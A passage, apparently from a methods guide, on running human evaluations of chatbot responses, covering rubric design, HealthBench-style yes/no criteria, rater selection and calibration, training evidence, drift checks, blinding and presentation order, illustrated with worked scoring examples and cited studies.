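Raters can instead give an overall score directly. Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-RUBRIC* that the two methods can produce quite different results. In their study, 13 professional annotators held 223 conversations with chatbots about Microsoft's Azure cloud service. After each conversation, the annotator answered eight questions about qualities such as naturalness, conciseness and the use of citations, and scored overall satisfaction from 1 to 4.

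Hashemi and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict the satisfaction score from that person's answers to the eight questions, supplemented by GPT-3.5's ratings of the conversation. The predicted and actual scores had a correlation of 0.72, so the prediction accounted for only about half of the variation in satisfaction (0.72² ≈ 0.52). The rest may come from qualities the eight questions did not cover, inconsistent scoring or faults in the prediction.

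People also combined the criteria in different ways. When the network used one formula for everybody, the correlation fell to 0.58. Adjusting the predictions to each person's use of the 1–4 scale raised it to 0.65. The remaining gap suggests that some people gave more weight than others to qualities such as conciseness.

A calculated score applies the organisers' weights to every rater, which suits a study with a fixed standard. A direct score reflects what each rater cares about, so it is better for finding out whether users are satisfied. Collecting both takes little extra time. If raters often give a response an 8 on every criterion but a 5 overall, the rubric is probably missing a criterion.

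### Many yes-or-no criteria instead of one score

Raters can also answer a list of yes-or-no questions instead of using a ten-point scale. The best-known example is HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical responses. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar Chinese test, reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025). A response's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total of the positive points. A negative result counts as 0.

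Take an invented question about chest pain that spreads to the left arm, with four criteria:

- advises calling an ambulance now (+10)
- explains why the symptoms could be serious (+6)
- uses plain language (+4)
- suggests waiting until morning (−8)

The positive points add up to 20. A response that meets only the first three criteria scores 20/20 = 1. One that explains the danger in plain language but recommends waiting scores (6 + 4 − 8)/20 = 0.1.

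Suppose a response meets all four criteria because it advises calling an ambulance but then adds that the user could also see how things are in the morning. It scores (20 − 8)/20 = 0.6, although the added advice could kill someone. Under a 1–10 rubric with a cap for dangerous advice, it would get a 1 or 2. *ClinConsensus* gives no credit to a response that meets too few of its 30 criteria, but this rule would not catch one dangerous sentence in an otherwise thorough response.

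Yes-or-no criteria show developers exactly what a response lacked, which a score of 6 out of 10 does not. They also leave raters less room to be generally harsh or lenient. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by physicians and found that differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variance.

The physicians still disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Criteria that called for a value judgement caused slightly more disagreement than factual ones, but the type of criterion, its length and the length of the response together explained only about 1% of the disagreement. More precise wording would therefore probably not have helped much. But in RubricBench, the two lists set different requirements, and accuracy changed a great deal. Time is probably better spent deciding what a good response needs than refining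 the wording.

Writing the criteria takes the most work. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) describes how GPT-4.1 graded 3,474 of Google's AI-generated search summaries against HealthBench's criteria. Of the 41,180 criteria, 85% were each written for a single conversation, so nobody could reuse them for a new question. A set of score bands, by contrast, works for every request in its category.

A list of checks also suits some categories better than others. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no criteria may not capture the quality of creative writing, which varies by degrees. For example, a story can have a plot, a setting and an ending and still be lifeless. For most studies, a sensible compromise is to use yes-or-no questions for facts, explicit instructions and errors that cap the score, and a 1–10 scale for the rest.

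### Two rubrics and two flawed responses

The following rubrics use the same five bands for different kinds of request.

| Score | Factual question | Short story |
|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | Correct, complete and so clear that an expert would change nothing | Follows every instruction and has a character, image or turn that readers will remember |
| 7–8 | Correct and complete, with small faults in clarity or length | Follows every instruction and holds together, with some flat or familiar passages |
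| 5–6 | Correct main answer, but a detail is wrong or a part is missing | Readable but predictable, or breaks one instruction |
| 3–4 | Correct main answer, but too vague or incomplete to be useful | Weak plot or clumsy language, or breaks several instructions |
| 1–2 | Wrong main answer, irrelevant or dangerous | Not a story, or not on the subject |

For factual questions, a wrong detail caps the score at 6, and a wrong main answer caps it at 2. For stories, breaking one instruction caps the score at 6, breaking several caps it at 4, and missing the requested subject caps it at 2.

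Suppose the factual question is why we have leap years. The response explains clearly that the Earth takes about 365¼ days to go round the Sun, so a calendar of 365 days would slip by about a day every four years. It ends with the claim that every fourth year is a leap year, including 2100. That is wrong, because a year that ends in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. A rater gives 6 for correctness, 7 for completeness and 9 for clarity. With weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, the weighted average is

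$$0.5 \times 6 + 0.3 \times 7 + 0.2 \times 9 = 6.9$$

and the cap lowers it to 6.

The other request is for a story of at most 300 words about a lighthouse keeper's last night at work, without dialogue. In the response, the keeper lights the lamp for a ship that was scrapped years ago. The idea is original and beautifully told, but in the last line the keeper says "Goodnight" to the lamp. A rater who counts this as dialogue gives 5 for following instructions, 8 for plot and character, 9 for language and 9 for originality. With equal weights the average is 7.75, and the cap lowers it to 6.

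Another rater might argue that dialogue takes two speakers and give 10 for following instructions. If this rater gives the same scores as the first for everything else, the average is 9 and no cap applies. The two raters' final scores then differ by three points, even though they agree about the story itself.

### Revising the rubric after a trial

Organisers can find most problems of this kind by having two or three people score 20 or 30 responses, ranging from very good to very bad, before the real session. The raters then compare their scores on each criterion and look for the reason for each large difference. In the lighthouse example, they would add a line to the rubric on whether one spoken word counts as dialogue.

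Average agreement across all criteria can hide low agreement on one of them. In *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues, 2026), two trained people scored 30 remarks that surgeons made to trainees during operations. They used six five-point scales that a model wrote, with a description of the behaviour that earns each score. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.79 for encouragement but only 0.44 for timeliness.

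With 30 items, such figures are rough. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 0.46 to 0.91 for encouragement and 0.24 to 0.58 for timeliness. Low agreement in a trial is a reason to discuss the criterion, but the level of agreement doesn't prove whether a criterion is good or bad.

A trial can also show which criteria are unnecessary. Hashemi and colleagues removed their questions one at a time and measured how well GPT-3.5's answers to the remaining questions predicted people's satisfaction. Removing the question about redundancy lowered the correlation only from 0.350 to 0.348, while removing the one about whether the chatbot cited sources lowered it to 0.075. Organisers could do the same with human scores, though they would need more than 30 responses.

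Reading many responses before the session also helps set the standard for creativity. In preparation for POLLUX, experts read the answers of 20 models to the same 36 requests. Stories that seemed original on their own turned out to share stock details. When asked for a tense conversation between lovers, many models described rain outside the window and whitened knuckles. Martynov and colleagues later showed these texts to their raters so that the raters would not mistake a cliché for a new idea.

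After revising the rubric, the organisers should test it on new responses, since raters will remember the old ones, and then make no further changes. If the rules change during the real session, earlier and later scores are no longer comparable, and someone has to score the earlier responses again. The raters still need training on the final version.

### Why an 8 in one category may not equal an 8 in another

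The leap-year response and the lighthouse story both got a 6 because the organisers chose the same cap for two different kinds of fault. Anyone who trusts the leap-year response will be wrong about whether 2100 is a leap year, whereas the story would be excellent with one word deleted.

The top of the scale also differs between categories. In AlignBench, a score of 9 or 10 is for responses far better than the reference answer. A correct solution to a mathematics problem is hard to improve on, so it may stay at 8, but a talented writer can easily outdo a reference answer that is a human-edited GPT-4 draft. The best model averaged 7.80 in mathematics and 8.67 in writing. It may have been better at writing, or high scores may have been easier to get in that category.

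If the mathematics rubric is one point too strict for every model, the ranking by average score across categories does not change, as long as all models answer the same requests. The ranking can change when one rubric spreads scores more widely than another. In this invented example, mathematics scores have a standard deviation of 3 because responses are mostly right or wrong, while writing scores have a standard deviation of 0.6.

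| | Mathematics | Writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 6.4 | 7.0 | 6.70 |
| Model Y | 6.0 | 7.3 | 6.65 |

X has the higher average, but Y wins if the organisers convert the scores to standard deviations before averaging, because X leads by only 0.13 standard deviations in mathematics and Y leads by 0.5 in writing. Neither calculation is automatically right, because the conversion gives both categories equal influence but inflates differences in writing that readers may hardly notice.

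The weight given to each category also affects how models compare. Liu and colleagues average mathematics with logical reasoning, average the other six categories separately, and then average the two results. Mathematics therefore counts for a quarter of the overall score and writing for a twelfth. Under this formula, GPT-3.5 Turbo led ChatGLM-Pro by 6.08 to 5.83. With equal weights for all eight categories, the scores would have been 6.45 and 6.42.

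One remedy is to define the bands in every category by what the user has to do next, so that a 5 or 6 always means "usable after changes". Another is to mix some human-written responses in with the models'. On POLLUX's 0–2 scale, human writers averaged 1.74 for translation and 1.39 for recommendations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.43 for translation, 0.31 below the human writers, and 1.65 for recommendations, 0.26 above them.

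A human baseline depends on the skill of its writers, who may have been better at translating than at giving advice, and POLLUX had few human responses in each category. Without a baseline, organisers can still publish the average score for each category and set the weights for any overall score before they see the results.

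## Selecting, training and calibrating the raters

Two people can apply the same rubric differently. One might give a 5 to an average response, while the other keeps 5 for responses that need a lot of work. Organisers can narrow these differences by choosing suitable raters and having them practise together on responses whose scores don't count. This practice, with the discussion that follows it, is called rater calibration.

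### Who should rate

*Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2024) compared four groups of raters on 30-turn conversations with four chatbots. One group of students chatted with the bots and rated their own conversations. Three other groups (students, crowdworkers and chatbot developers) then read and rated those conversations. All raters scored eight qualities from 1 to 5.

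In the table, agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The gap between chatbots is the average difference between two chatbots' mean scores, in standard deviations, across all pairs of chatbots.

| | Developers | Students who chatted | Students who read | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of raters | 3 | 46 | 8 | 32 |
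| Agreement within the group on overall quality | 0.61 | – | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Gap between chatbots: overall quality | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Gap between chatbots: grammar | 1.10 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Gap between chatbots: informativeness | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Gap between chatbots: not contradicting itself | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

Developers saw larger gaps between the chatbots than any other group on seven of the eight qualities, though on overall quality the difference was small. They may have noticed faults that other people miss, or marked down faults that other people don't mind. The study can't show which, because the conversations had no correct scores. Only three developers took part, all from one university chatbot project, so their higher agreement may come from working together rather than from expertise.

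Finch and colleagues got similar results from the other three groups when they compared chatbots, but not when they looked at single conversations. The alpha between students who chatted and crowdworkers who read the same conversation was only 0.23 for overall quality. Researchers who compare average scores can therefore choose between students and crowdworkers largely on cost, but they cannot assume that the groups are interchangeable if they need an accurate score for each response.

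Finch and colleagues advise against using developers as raters to find out what ordinary users would think. Developers also should not rate their own product, since they may recognise its style even when its name is hidden.

Crowdworkers with good records can still do careless work. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, accepted only crowdworkers with more than 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95%, but still had to reject 18.6% of participants, for reasons such as explanations that were copied, vague or inconsistent with their ratings. It is worth asking candidates to score a few responses and explain their scores before hiring them for the whole study.

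### When a category needs specialists

Raters without the relevant training will miss some errors. Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, tested chatbots on questions about painful nerve damage from diabetes. One of the dangerous responses recommended soaking the feet in warm water. Nerve damage can leave a patient unable to feel that the water is too hot, but most people would consider the advice sensible.

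A category needs specialist raters, at least for correctness and safety, if a careful lay rater with the rubric and a few minutes to look things up would miss an error serious enough to cap the score. Untrained raters also tend to focus on form more than content. When Clark and colleagues asked people to guess whether a person or a model had written a passage, 47% of a sample of their reasons concerned form, such as spelling or tone, and 25% concerned content.

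Raters do not need to be specialists when the right answer is already known. *EduIllustrate* (2026), which tested illustrated explanations of school problems, left correctness out of the human rating because it could be checked against a known solution. Its 20 raters scored seven other qualities. Lay raters may judge clarity better than specialists, who can easily overlook a term that a patient or pupil would not understand.

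### The calibration procedure

Raters start calibration by reading the rubric and some scored examples. For *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of AI tutors, raters studied a clearly safe response, a clearly unsafe one and a borderline one for each type of risk. The borderline example is probably the most useful, because raters seldom need help with the clear cases.

The raters then score a practice set alone, before hearing each other's opinions, so that any differences in how they read the rubric show in their scores. In *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025), raters instead went through the practice items together. This is a quick way to explain a task, but raters who would have disagreed may go along with whoever speaks first.

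Next, the organisers compare the scores on each criterion. Suppose three raters practise on a response to someone whose feet burn at night because of diabetes. The response explains the nerve damage correctly, suggests seeing a doctor and recommends a warm foot bath before bed. The raters use the weights from the leap-year example (50% for correctness, 30% for completeness and 20% for clarity), and dangerous advice caps the score at 2.

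| Rater | Correctness | Completeness | Clarity | Weighted average | Dangerous? | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 9 | 7.9 | No | 7.9 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7.2 | No | 7.2 |
| C | 8 | 7 | 9 | 7.9 | Yes | 2 |

If the raters saw only their final scores, they might spend the meeting arguing about whether C is too harsh. With the criterion scores, they can see that C disagrees with A only about the foot bath, so C can explain the danger and the group can settle the point quickly.

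Raters don't have time to discuss every small difference, so the organisers need a threshold for discussion. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), two raters scored ten chatbot responses and discussed gaps of two points or more. Their scale ran from 0 to 3, so two points covered two-thirds of it, equivalent to six points on a 1–10 scale. On a 1–10 scale, a three-point gap is a more sensible threshold, and raters should also discuss any disagreement about a cap. The organisers should also compare the raters' averages, since a rater who always scores one point low will never reach the threshold.

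Each decision goes into a written record, with the reason for it. In the example, the ruling might read, "Advice to warm a part of the body that may be numb counts as dangerous, even if the response says 'warm' rather than 'hot'." Wording the ruling as a general rule, rather than as "response 14 should get a 2", lets raters apply it to other responses, such as those that suggest heating pads or hot-water bottles.

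If a ruling shows that an anchor is unclear, the organisers should rewrite it. NCIEA's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) gives an example from school tests. The original rubric required "a thorough and accurate explanation" with at least two details that "clearly support the argument". The revision asked for the required concept and two supporting details. Changes of this type improved agreement by up to 30%. However, it is easier to specify what a short test answer should contain than what a chatbot response should contain. The gain also came partly from no longer asking raters to judge thoroughness, a quality that may be worth measuring.

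The raters then score a second set without discussion, to show whether they can apply the rulings to new responses. Those who reach a pass mark continue. SafeTutors required 80% agreement with the correct labels, on 30 practice items for some tasks and 15 for another. With so few items, the result is rather uncertain. A rater who would agree with the correct labels 70% of the time in the long run has a 30% chance of getting at least 12 out of 15, and a 16% chance of getting at least 24 out of 30. It is therefore better to give raters who narrowly fail feedback and another set than to dismiss them.

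With scores from 1 to 10, the pass mark for raters needs two parts. A rater might have to be within one point of the reference score on 80% of responses, and also have an average within half a point of the reference average. Without the second condition, someone who scores every response one point too low would pass with 100%. The organisers can have two or three experienced people score the responses separately and then agree on the reference scores. Creative writing rarely has one right score, so accepting a range is fairer.

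Comparing raters with reference scores is usually better than comparing them with one another. In EduIllustrate, raters who agreed too little with the group after a five-item trial got extra feedback. Such feedback helps raters who misread the rubric, but it also puts pressure on a rater who is right when the others are wrong, as C was about the foot bath.

### Two protocols and the agreement that followed

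Gu and colleagues describe their calibration in detail, and so does *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026). In the second study, the raters listened to recordings of calls with a customer-support voice agent.

| | Gu and colleagues | Sayyad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Four pain physicians and a nurse | Three contractors new to the product |
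| Practice set | 25 responses to five questions | 5 calls |
| Discussion | Structured meeting after independent scoring | Meeting with a moderator after independent scoring |
| Main set | 300 responses to 60 other questions | 209 calls |
| Scales | 1–5 for accuracy; checklists for the rest | 1–5 for eight qualities |
| Agreement | ICC of 0.874 to 0.881; kappa of 0.874 for safety | Alpha of −0.15 to 0.08 |

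The pain specialists had between 3 and 27 years of experience. They first met to discuss the distinctions most likely to cause trouble, such as when a missing fact makes a response unsafe rather than just incomplete. They then scored all 300 responses separately, and Gu and colleagues locked these scores and calculated agreement before the panel met again to settle its differences. The ICCs are remarkably high given that they are for a single rater and count differences in how harshly raters score as error. For comparison, Li and colleagues' study of grading scales implies an ICC of 0.42 for one student scoring MT-Bench responses from 0 to 10.

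Calibration probably explains only part of the agreement. For every question, Gu and colleagues had listed six points that a good response should cover, so the raters had less to decide for themselves. The chatbots also differed widely, with median accuracy ranging from 3 to 4.5 out of 5, and large differences between items raise the ICC. These effects can't be separated without scores from before the meeting or from an uncalibrated panel.

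In the voice-agent study, the three contractors discussed their disagreements on each quality and agreed on how to interpret the rubric. They left the anchors unchanged and took only informal notes. In the main round, their agreement was barely better than chance, and on some qualities it was worse than chance. Their average scores also remained far apart. For audio clarity, one rater averaged 3.66 and another 4.78.

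Sayyad and colleagues attribute the low alphas to scores bunched near the top of the scale, where there is little variation for raters to agree about. This fits the scores for the agent's handling of accents, which averaged 4.88 and on which all three raters were within one point of each other for 88.5% of calls, but it does not explain the rest. For speech clarity, the paper cites 90.9% agreement within one point, but that figure compares an automatic judge with the average of the three human raters. The human raters were all within one point of each other on only 50.7% of calls. For sound quality during interruptions, where scores averaged 3.20 and had plenty of room to vary, the figure was 17.7%.

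The raters evidently still had different standards after the meeting. Five calls are few for learning eight qualities, since they can hardly include good, middling and bad examples of each. A second practice set would have exposed the problem before the raters scored 209 calls. Sayyad and colleagues recommend rewriting the rubric for two of the qualities, because people disagreed about what it meant.

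### Whether training works

Most research on rater training comes from the workplace, where managers score employees. The best-supported method is frame-of-reference training, which is close to the procedure above. A trainer explains each criterion and describes behaviour at different levels, the trainees score practice examples, and the trainer then gives the correct scores and explains them. Woehr and Huffcutt's *Rater training for performance appraisal* (1994) pooled the early studies and compared this method with three others, including teaching raters about common errors such as leniency. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) included over four times as many studies and confirmed that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate.

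Roch and colleagues found that training improved some kinds of accuracy more than others. One of the largest gains was in Borman's differential accuracy, the correlation between a rater's scores and the correct ones. This correlation is not affected by a rater's overall severity, so organisers can expect training to improve how raters rank responses more reliably than it removes harshness. They may still need to correct for severity statistically.

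In *Rater training*, McCusker and Hauenstein (2017) examined which components of training helped. Repeated practice made ratings more accurate, and feedback strengthened the effect. Instruction in how to rate accurately improved agreement between raters but did not further improve accuracy. For chatbot raters, this suggests spending most of the session on scoring responses and learning the correct scores, with only a short introduction to the rubric.

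Studies in medical education give mixed results:

- Watari, Ohtsuka and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy*, randomly assigned 36 physical therapists to two 90-minute online sessions or to studying the rubric alone. The trained group's scores agreed better with the correct scores, both straight afterwards and at a later follow-up.
- In a study of how well junior doctors teach, described in *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument*, the ICC between raters rose from 0.04 to 0.64 after training.
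- Maniar, in *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, randomly assigned 47 surgeons to training or no training before they scored trainees' suturing and knot-tying. Training had no significant effect.
- *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* describes a 2014 trial in which 21 physicians scored videos of students. A 90-minute workshop made no measurable difference to accuracy, but trained raters were stricter than untrained ones.

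Part of the explanation may be how well the raters agreed initially. *Rater Training in Medical Education* reports on eight surgeons who used a checklist to score a video of a simple knot. Reliability was 0.80 without training, which left little room for improvement, and 0.71 in the trained group. Chatbot raters with a new rubric are probably more like the junior doctors' raters, who barely agreed before training. However, the junior doctor study compared the same raters before and after training, so some of the gain may come from getting used to the form.

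Very short training seems to do little, at least for judging whether a person or a machine wrote a text. In the study by Clark and colleagues, untrained people could not tell GPT-3's stories, news articles and recipes from human ones, and were right 49.9% of the time. Three other groups, 1,170 people in all, were briefly trained first. One read advice on what to look for, one practised on three examples with explanations, and one compared pairs of human and machine texts. Accuracy reached 55% at best. Only practice on examples significantly improved overall accuracy, and its gains of 2 percentage points for news, 6 for recipes and 9 for stories were not significant separately.

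This result is weaker evidence about scoring with a rubric. GPT-3's short texts may have contained few reliable clues to their origin, in which case no training could have helped much, whereas raters can find a factual error in a chatbot's response. Still, the study is a good reason not to count a page of instructions as training.

Longer training has limits too. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills*, a Google study, Globerson, Keeling and colleagues (2026) had two education experts read conversations in which people worked on a task with AI teammates. The experts scored the people, not the AI, from 1 to 4 on resolving conflicts and managing the project. Agreement was moderate, with kappas of 0.45 to 0.64, "even after several rounds of rater calibration". These figures cover both the scores and the decision whether a conversation contained enough evidence to score.

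Further practice might have raised the kappas slightly, but people can reasonably interpret some behaviour in more than one way. The same is true of humour or tact in a chatbot's response. If agreement stops improving after two or three practice sets, hiring more raters and averaging their scores will probably help more than another meeting.

### Checking for drift

Raters who start with the same standard may depart from it over time, which is called drift. After a week of poor responses, an ordinary one can begin to look good, and tired raters may stop checking facts. *Frame of reference rater training issues* found that training could still improve accuracy two weeks later, but those raters had not spent the two weeks scoring hundreds of responses.

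According to NCIEA, educational testing programmes usually check raters by mixing in responses that experts have already scored. The organisers compare each rater's scores with the experts' and may retrain the rater, have the work rescored or dismiss the rater. For example, a rater might score ten such responses a week and average 0.1 points below the experts in the first week, 0.3 in the second and 1.0 in the third. After the 1.0-point gap, the organisers should talk to the rater, assign a short practice set and review that week's scores.

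Agreement between raters is a poor substitute for this check, because two raters who both become a point stricter will agree as much as before.

Another method is to show raters some responses twice. In *ESC-Skills* (2026), a study of emotional support scored from 1 to 5, 5% of the items were duplicates. The rule was to exclude any rater whose two scores differed by two points or more on over 20% of the duplicates. A rater with 100 items would see five duplicates and be excluded for differing that much on two. Duplicates catch carelessness better than drift in a rater's standards, unless the two copies appear far apart.

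Drift distorts comparisons between models less if raters score responses from all the models each day, in random order, because a stricter standard then lowers all the models' averages about equally. It can still distort comparisons between categories. If raters score mathematics in the first week and stories in the third, the stories may seem worse only because the raters have become harsher.

### How calibration goes wrong

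One mistake is to practise on responses that are also in the main set. Suppose raters discuss 20 responses and then score 100 that include those 20. If they give identical scores to 95% of the responses they discussed and 50% of the others, overall agreement is 59%, but it would be only 50% on new responses. It is best to set aside whole requests for practice, with all their responses, as Gu and colleagues did, because a ruling about one response to a request often settles how to score every other response to it.

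Raters in a meeting can also agree out of deference. In a panel like the pain specialists', a doctor with three years of experience may hesitate to contradict one with 27. If the junior doctor gives a response 4, the senior gives it 8 and everyone settles on 8, the group has learned the senior doctor's taste and perhaps missed a real fault. A moderator can show the scores without names and ask the most junior rater to speak first. The group should then base its decision on the rubric or on a fact that anyone can check.

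Agreement figures are misleading when raters have to redo their scores until they agree. In *Interpersonal Memory Matters*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that bring up topics from earlier conversations. They recruited six students, who had to pass a test on ten dialogues before scoring the chatbots from 0 to 2. Two students scored each dialogue, and a third decided when they disagreed. The organisers reviewed the scores daily and made the raters rescore that day's batch if agreement fell below 0.6. Wu and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.70 and described it as substantial agreement.

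That figure no longer measures how well people agree when they score independently, because the organisers had rejected batches that showed low agreement. Even raters who learned nothing from the first attempt would appear to improve. Suppose their true kappa is 0.55, and the daily figures vary around it by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1. About 31% of batches reach 0.6 at the first attempt. If the raters redo every other batch until it passes, and each attempt is a fresh draw, the accepted batches average

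$$0.55 + 0.1 \times \frac{0.352}{0.309} \approx 0.66$$

where 0.352 is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off, half a standard deviation above the mean, and 0.309 is the area beyond it. The raters' real agreement is still 0.55. With only one repeat for each failed batch, the average would be about 0.59, so the size of the distortion depends on how often work goes back.

The rule also changes how people rate. Students who know they must redo the day's work if they disagree have a reason to guess their partner's score, and on a 0–2 scale the safe guess is often 1. They may also remember which dialogues were difficult and move towards the obvious score. These effects would add to the statistical one, raising the kappa without improving the scores.

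Wu and colleagues had a sensible aim, since low agreement can be a sign of careless work. They could have retrained the raters after a day of low agreement, kept the first scores for calculating agreement and used the corrected ones only for comparing chatbots. Gu and colleagues' specialists also revised their scores in a meeting, but Gu and colleagues calculated the ICCs from the scores the specialists had locked before it.

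Asking raters to repeat comparisons is harmless when the reason has nothing to do with other raters' opinions. In *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards*, raters had to redo a sequence if comparisons were missing or if their choices went in a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Filling in missing answers introduces no bias. But a circle may be either a mistake or a sign that the three are about equally good, and a rater who has to remove it will look more certain than they were.

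## Running a blind rating session and checking its quality

Even well-trained raters can give a response the wrong score because they recognise the model, have just read an unusually bad response or have stopped reading carefully. The organisers can prevent much of this by preparing and assigning the responses carefully. Test items hidden among the real ones expose some of the remaining errors.

### Hiding the model's name

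People judge a text differently when they think they know who wrote it. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 1,050 people rated advice labelled as the work of a human, an AI or both. They found it more empathic and reliable when it was labelled as human work, but no easier to understand. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people judged which passage better matched a literary style. They chose the AI's passage 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% when the labels were swapped.

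Two clinical studies provide examples of documented blind rating sessions. In *Exploring LLM-based chatbot effectiveness in answering questions*, Smyth and Tsichlaki (2026) tested three chatbots on 20 questions about jaw surgery. They put all 60 responses into one document in random order, without the chatbots' names, and two raters scored them independently. In *Psychological support for depression and anxiety across chronic illness contexts*, Xiao, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave each response a random code. Two medically trained raters saw each response with its code and the patient's message, and scored it without consulting each other.

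Responses can contain clues to which chatbot wrote them even after its name is removed. *Mapping the Reliability-Readability Gap in the Education of Patients* removed logos, file names, time stamps and any sentence in which a chatbot identified itself, but it kept the links, and some web addresses may have contained tracking codes that identified the chatbot. Requests such as "Who made you?" are best left out, because removing the name would also remove the answer.

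Codes can bias raters if each model keeps the same one throughout. In *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia*, each model had the same letter for all 40 questions, so a rater who liked C's first ten responses could expect the eleventh to be good too. For *Accuracy and Knowledge Base Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o, Gemini-2.0-Flash, and DeepSeek-V3*, researchers reassigned the letters at random for every question. The simplest method is to give every response its own code, such as R117, and have someone who isn't a rater keep the key until scoring ends.

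### What style still reveals

Models have recognisable habits of wording. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a program on 10,000 responses from each of five chatbots. The program then identified which chatbot had written a new response 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. With four smaller models, accuracy was 96.3%, and it fell only to 91.4% when the models had to write plain text without lists or bold type.

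People seem to be much worse at this. In *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, three orthodontists reviewed 30 responses they had already scored and guessed which of three models wrote each one. They were right 42%, 38% and 47% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The researchers reasonably concluded that the blinding had worked, but 30 guesses per person are too few to rule out some recognition.

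Blinding can also fail almost completely. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* compared models with and without access to clinical guidelines. The researchers deleted all citations, but three experts could still tell which responses had used the guidelines, with 98.5% accuracy compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers suspect that these responses were recognisable partly because they were more complete. Editing the responses to hide that difference would change the quality the experts were supposed to score.

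Formatting needs a similar compromise. *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* gave all responses the same font, spacing and heading style but kept each model's lists and wording. This removes superficial clues to the source while keeping the choices that affect how easy a response is to use. Plain text makes sense only if the study is about content alone. Either way, it is worth asking raters afterwards to guess the source of a sample of responses, and publishing the result.

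### Random order

A score can depend on the item before it. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) analysed scores that crowdworkers gave to machine translations on a 100-point scale. At least 15 people scored each batch, all in the same order. A translation scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good translation than after a bad one. Averaging 15 people's scores only reduced the gap to 0.12, because they had all just read the same preceding translation. On a 1–10 scale with a standard deviation of 2, a gap of 0.12 standard deviations would be about a quarter of a point.

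In this case, scores moved towards the previous score, which is called assimilation. They can also move away from it, which is called a contrast effect. One rater in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after several highly subjective texts, the next ones seemed more objective than they otherwise would have.

The preceding response can push a score up or down, so organisers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. Mathur and colleagues recommend a separate random order for each rater, so that the same response follows a good one for some raters and a bad one for others. The effect then largely averages out across raters, although it still adds noise to each person's scores.

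Raters also need time to learn how good and bad the responses get. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 people scored five items, two people for each of the 120 possible orders. Average scores for the five items were closest together when the items came first and further apart when they came later. The two weakest items' scores dropped the most when they came late. Starting each session with a few uncounted warm-up responses of varied quality should reduce this problem.

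### One response at a time or several together

Raters can score responses to the same request on separate screens or side by side. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators marked errors in Japanese translations and scored them from 0 to 100, with one to four translations on the screen. Nine AI systems and a human translator produced the translations. The gaps in the table are average differences in points.

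| Translations on screen | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per passage (seconds) | 77.8 | 55.4 | 53.7 | 59.3 |
| Gap between two raters' scores | 20.0 | 19.0 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| Gap between one rater's scores for duplicates | 9.7 | 14.1 | 10.5 | 8.4 |
| Gap between best and worst translator's averages | 22.4 | 17.5 | 18.7 | 16.5 |

Rating three translations at a time was fastest and brought different raters' scores closest together, but it did not make individual raters more consistent with themselves. The contrast effect was small. A stronger translation on the same screen lowered a score by about 0.5 points on average, equivalent to less than 0.05 points on a 1–10 scale.

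The layout had a larger effect on the averages. The weakest system averaged 58.0 when its translations appeared alone and 64.5 when they appeared in threes, and the human translator rose from fifth place to third. Because scores from the two layouts are not interchangeable, organisers should not switch layouts halfway through a study.

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) also found an advantage in showing two translations together in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*. When the same error appeared in both Chinese-to-English translations, professionals marked it consistently 67.5% of the time, compared with 26.8% when they saw one translation at a time. Similarly, seeing a warning in one chatbot response might help raters notice that the other response omits it.

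Side-by-side scoring therefore suits studies that rank models. Scoring responses one at a time is safer for judging whether they are good enough, since most users see only one. Responses shown together should be in random order. In *Evaluating search-enabled large language model interfaces for mpox public health consultation*, raters saw six responses to each question as a block, but the researchers did not randomise the order within it, so a model's position may have affected its scores.

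### Who scores what

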